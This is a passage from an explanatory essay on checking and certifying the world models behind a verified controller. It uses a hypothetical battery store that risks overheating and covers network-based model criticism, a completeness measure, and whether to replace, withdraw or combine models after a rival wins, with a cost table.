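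Suppose an engineer ranks the hours by how far A's forecasts were from what happened. The 20 hours when a battery overheated come first, including 8 cool hours in which A had actually overstated the risk. If the engineer instead ranks the hours by how far A's forecasts were from those of a network that had learned B's forecasts, the first 200 are exactly the hot hours.

Agrawal and colleagues tried this on about 15 million answers to dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. In the case where their simple model was furthest from the data, over 99% of 649 people had apparently chosen to kill four humans to save a dog and three cats. Both the simple model and the network strongly predicted the opposite, which suggests the data were misleading. Comparing the two models led them to add principles about differences in age and sex to the simple one, which closed much of the accuracy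 gap. They also identified three more specific effects and confirmed them in new experiments.

The method requires the network to be closer to the truth than the noisy data are. Agrawal and colleagues took the network's win over the simple model as a sign that the network was close enough, and a win in a contest provides the same sign. *Automated scientific minimization of regret* (2025) automates the procedure.

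A network can also show how much is missing. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019) sets out a measure by the economist Drew Fudenberg and colleagues, in which e is the average prediction error:

completeness = (e(baseline) − e(model)) / (e(baseline) − e(best possible))

With the log score and the earlier baseline of 0.03 from other battery stores, A improves on the baseline by 1.9 nats over 1,000 hours and B by 9.8, so A's completeness is 20%. If nobody knows B, the network's error can be used in place of the lowest possible error. If the network's forecasts are worse than the best possible ones, A will look more complete than it is.

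A's completeness depends on which variables the forecaster may use. Without temperature or anything related to it, the best possible forecast is 0.02 in every hour, and A's completeness is 100%. High completeness therefore doesn't rule out that a variable nobody recorded could improve the forecast.

*Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) observes that machine-learning models generally achieve high completeness but tend to be less restrictive as a result. *Theory as data compression* (2026) explains that restrictiveness measures how poorly a model fits made-up datasets. A network that can fit almost anything may reveal a large gap in A without indicating the cause.

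### When a losing critic is right

Suppose a critic warns that the chance of overheating rises to 0.5 if a cooling fan fails, and submits A with this one rule added. If no fan fails during the test, the two programs make the same forecast every hour and tie. A judge who required a lead would reject the rival, even though the data contained no evidence about the added rule.

Efforts to prevent a real danger can also hide it. Suppose a technician brings in portable coolers on hot days, which keeps the chance of overheating at 0.02 in all weather. Without the coolers, it would be 0.06 in hot hours. A critic who submits 0.06 for hot hours and 0.02 for cool ones will lose to A by about 3.8 nats over 1,000 hours. But the critic is right that heat raises the risk when there are no coolers, and the operator will find this out when the technician is away.

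The judge can detect the first problem before looking at any outcomes, by using the inputs to work out how often the two forecasts differ and how large the rival's lead should be if it is right. If the expected lead is tiny, the judge should record the test as uninformative rather than as a loss for the critic. Discovering the coolers requires asking what the staff do on hot days, or briefly running the store without the coolers under close supervision.

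### Replace, withdraw or keep both

After a win, the operator could replace the incumbent and run the verifier again, or withdraw the certificate and switch the controller off until someone understands the result. The operator could also keep both models and let the controller run only when it meets the specification under each. Dalrymple and colleagues' definition allows keeping both, because a guarantee may rest on a set of world models.

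The table gives the average hourly cost of each response, assuming overheating costs $100 and an idle hour costs $3. B is true throughout. The cautious model puts the chance of overheating at 0.06 in every hour.

| Response | B beats A | C beats B | B beats the cautious model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the win | $2.00 | $1.40 | $3.00 |
| Replace the incumbent | $1.40 | $2.00 | $1.40 |
| Withdraw the certificate | $3.00 | $3.00 | $3.00 |
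| Require both models to pass | $1.40 | $1.40 | $3.00 |

Replacement works well if the better forecaster is also right about the danger. It fails when C beats B through better fan forecasts.

Requiring both models to pass prevents this, since a new model can only add restrictions. It is also stricter than averaging the models, because B can stop the controller in hot hours even if the judge gives it a weight of only 8%. But if the operator never retires a model, one overly cautious model can keep the store switched off forever. Restrictions from less extreme models also add up. Keeping the demand model alongside A and B would switch the store off in cool hours with heavy demand, at an extra cost of 16 cents an hour.

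Each model also needs its own proof and, if it uses different variables, its own translation of the specification. With ten models and weekly controller updates, the verifier would have to produce 520 proofs a year.

A reasonable policy is for the operator to add a winning rival to the set straight away, but to retire the incumbent only when the rival meets the earlier rule for new certificates, as B does against the cautious model but C does not against B. The same policy suits the two causal models of the warm cabinet. Slow charging keeps the average chance of overheating below 0.03 under both, so the store could charge slowly until the operator can run the coin-toss experiment.

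Withdrawal is expensive if the investigation is slow. Separating heat from demand may take 2,500 hours, and switching the store off for that long costs $4,000 more than running it only in cool hours. Withdrawal makes more sense when the win shows that A is seriously wrong but nobody can tell in which hours.

If the winner is an unreadable network, the operator can use it as a stop switch, turning the store off whenever the predicted chance of overheating is above 0.03. If the network has learned B's forecasts, this saves as much money as adopting B. The operator still has no valid certificate, because A's proof rests on a false model and the network has no proof. The arrangement also works only if the store is safe when turned off, so it would not suit an aircraft in flight.
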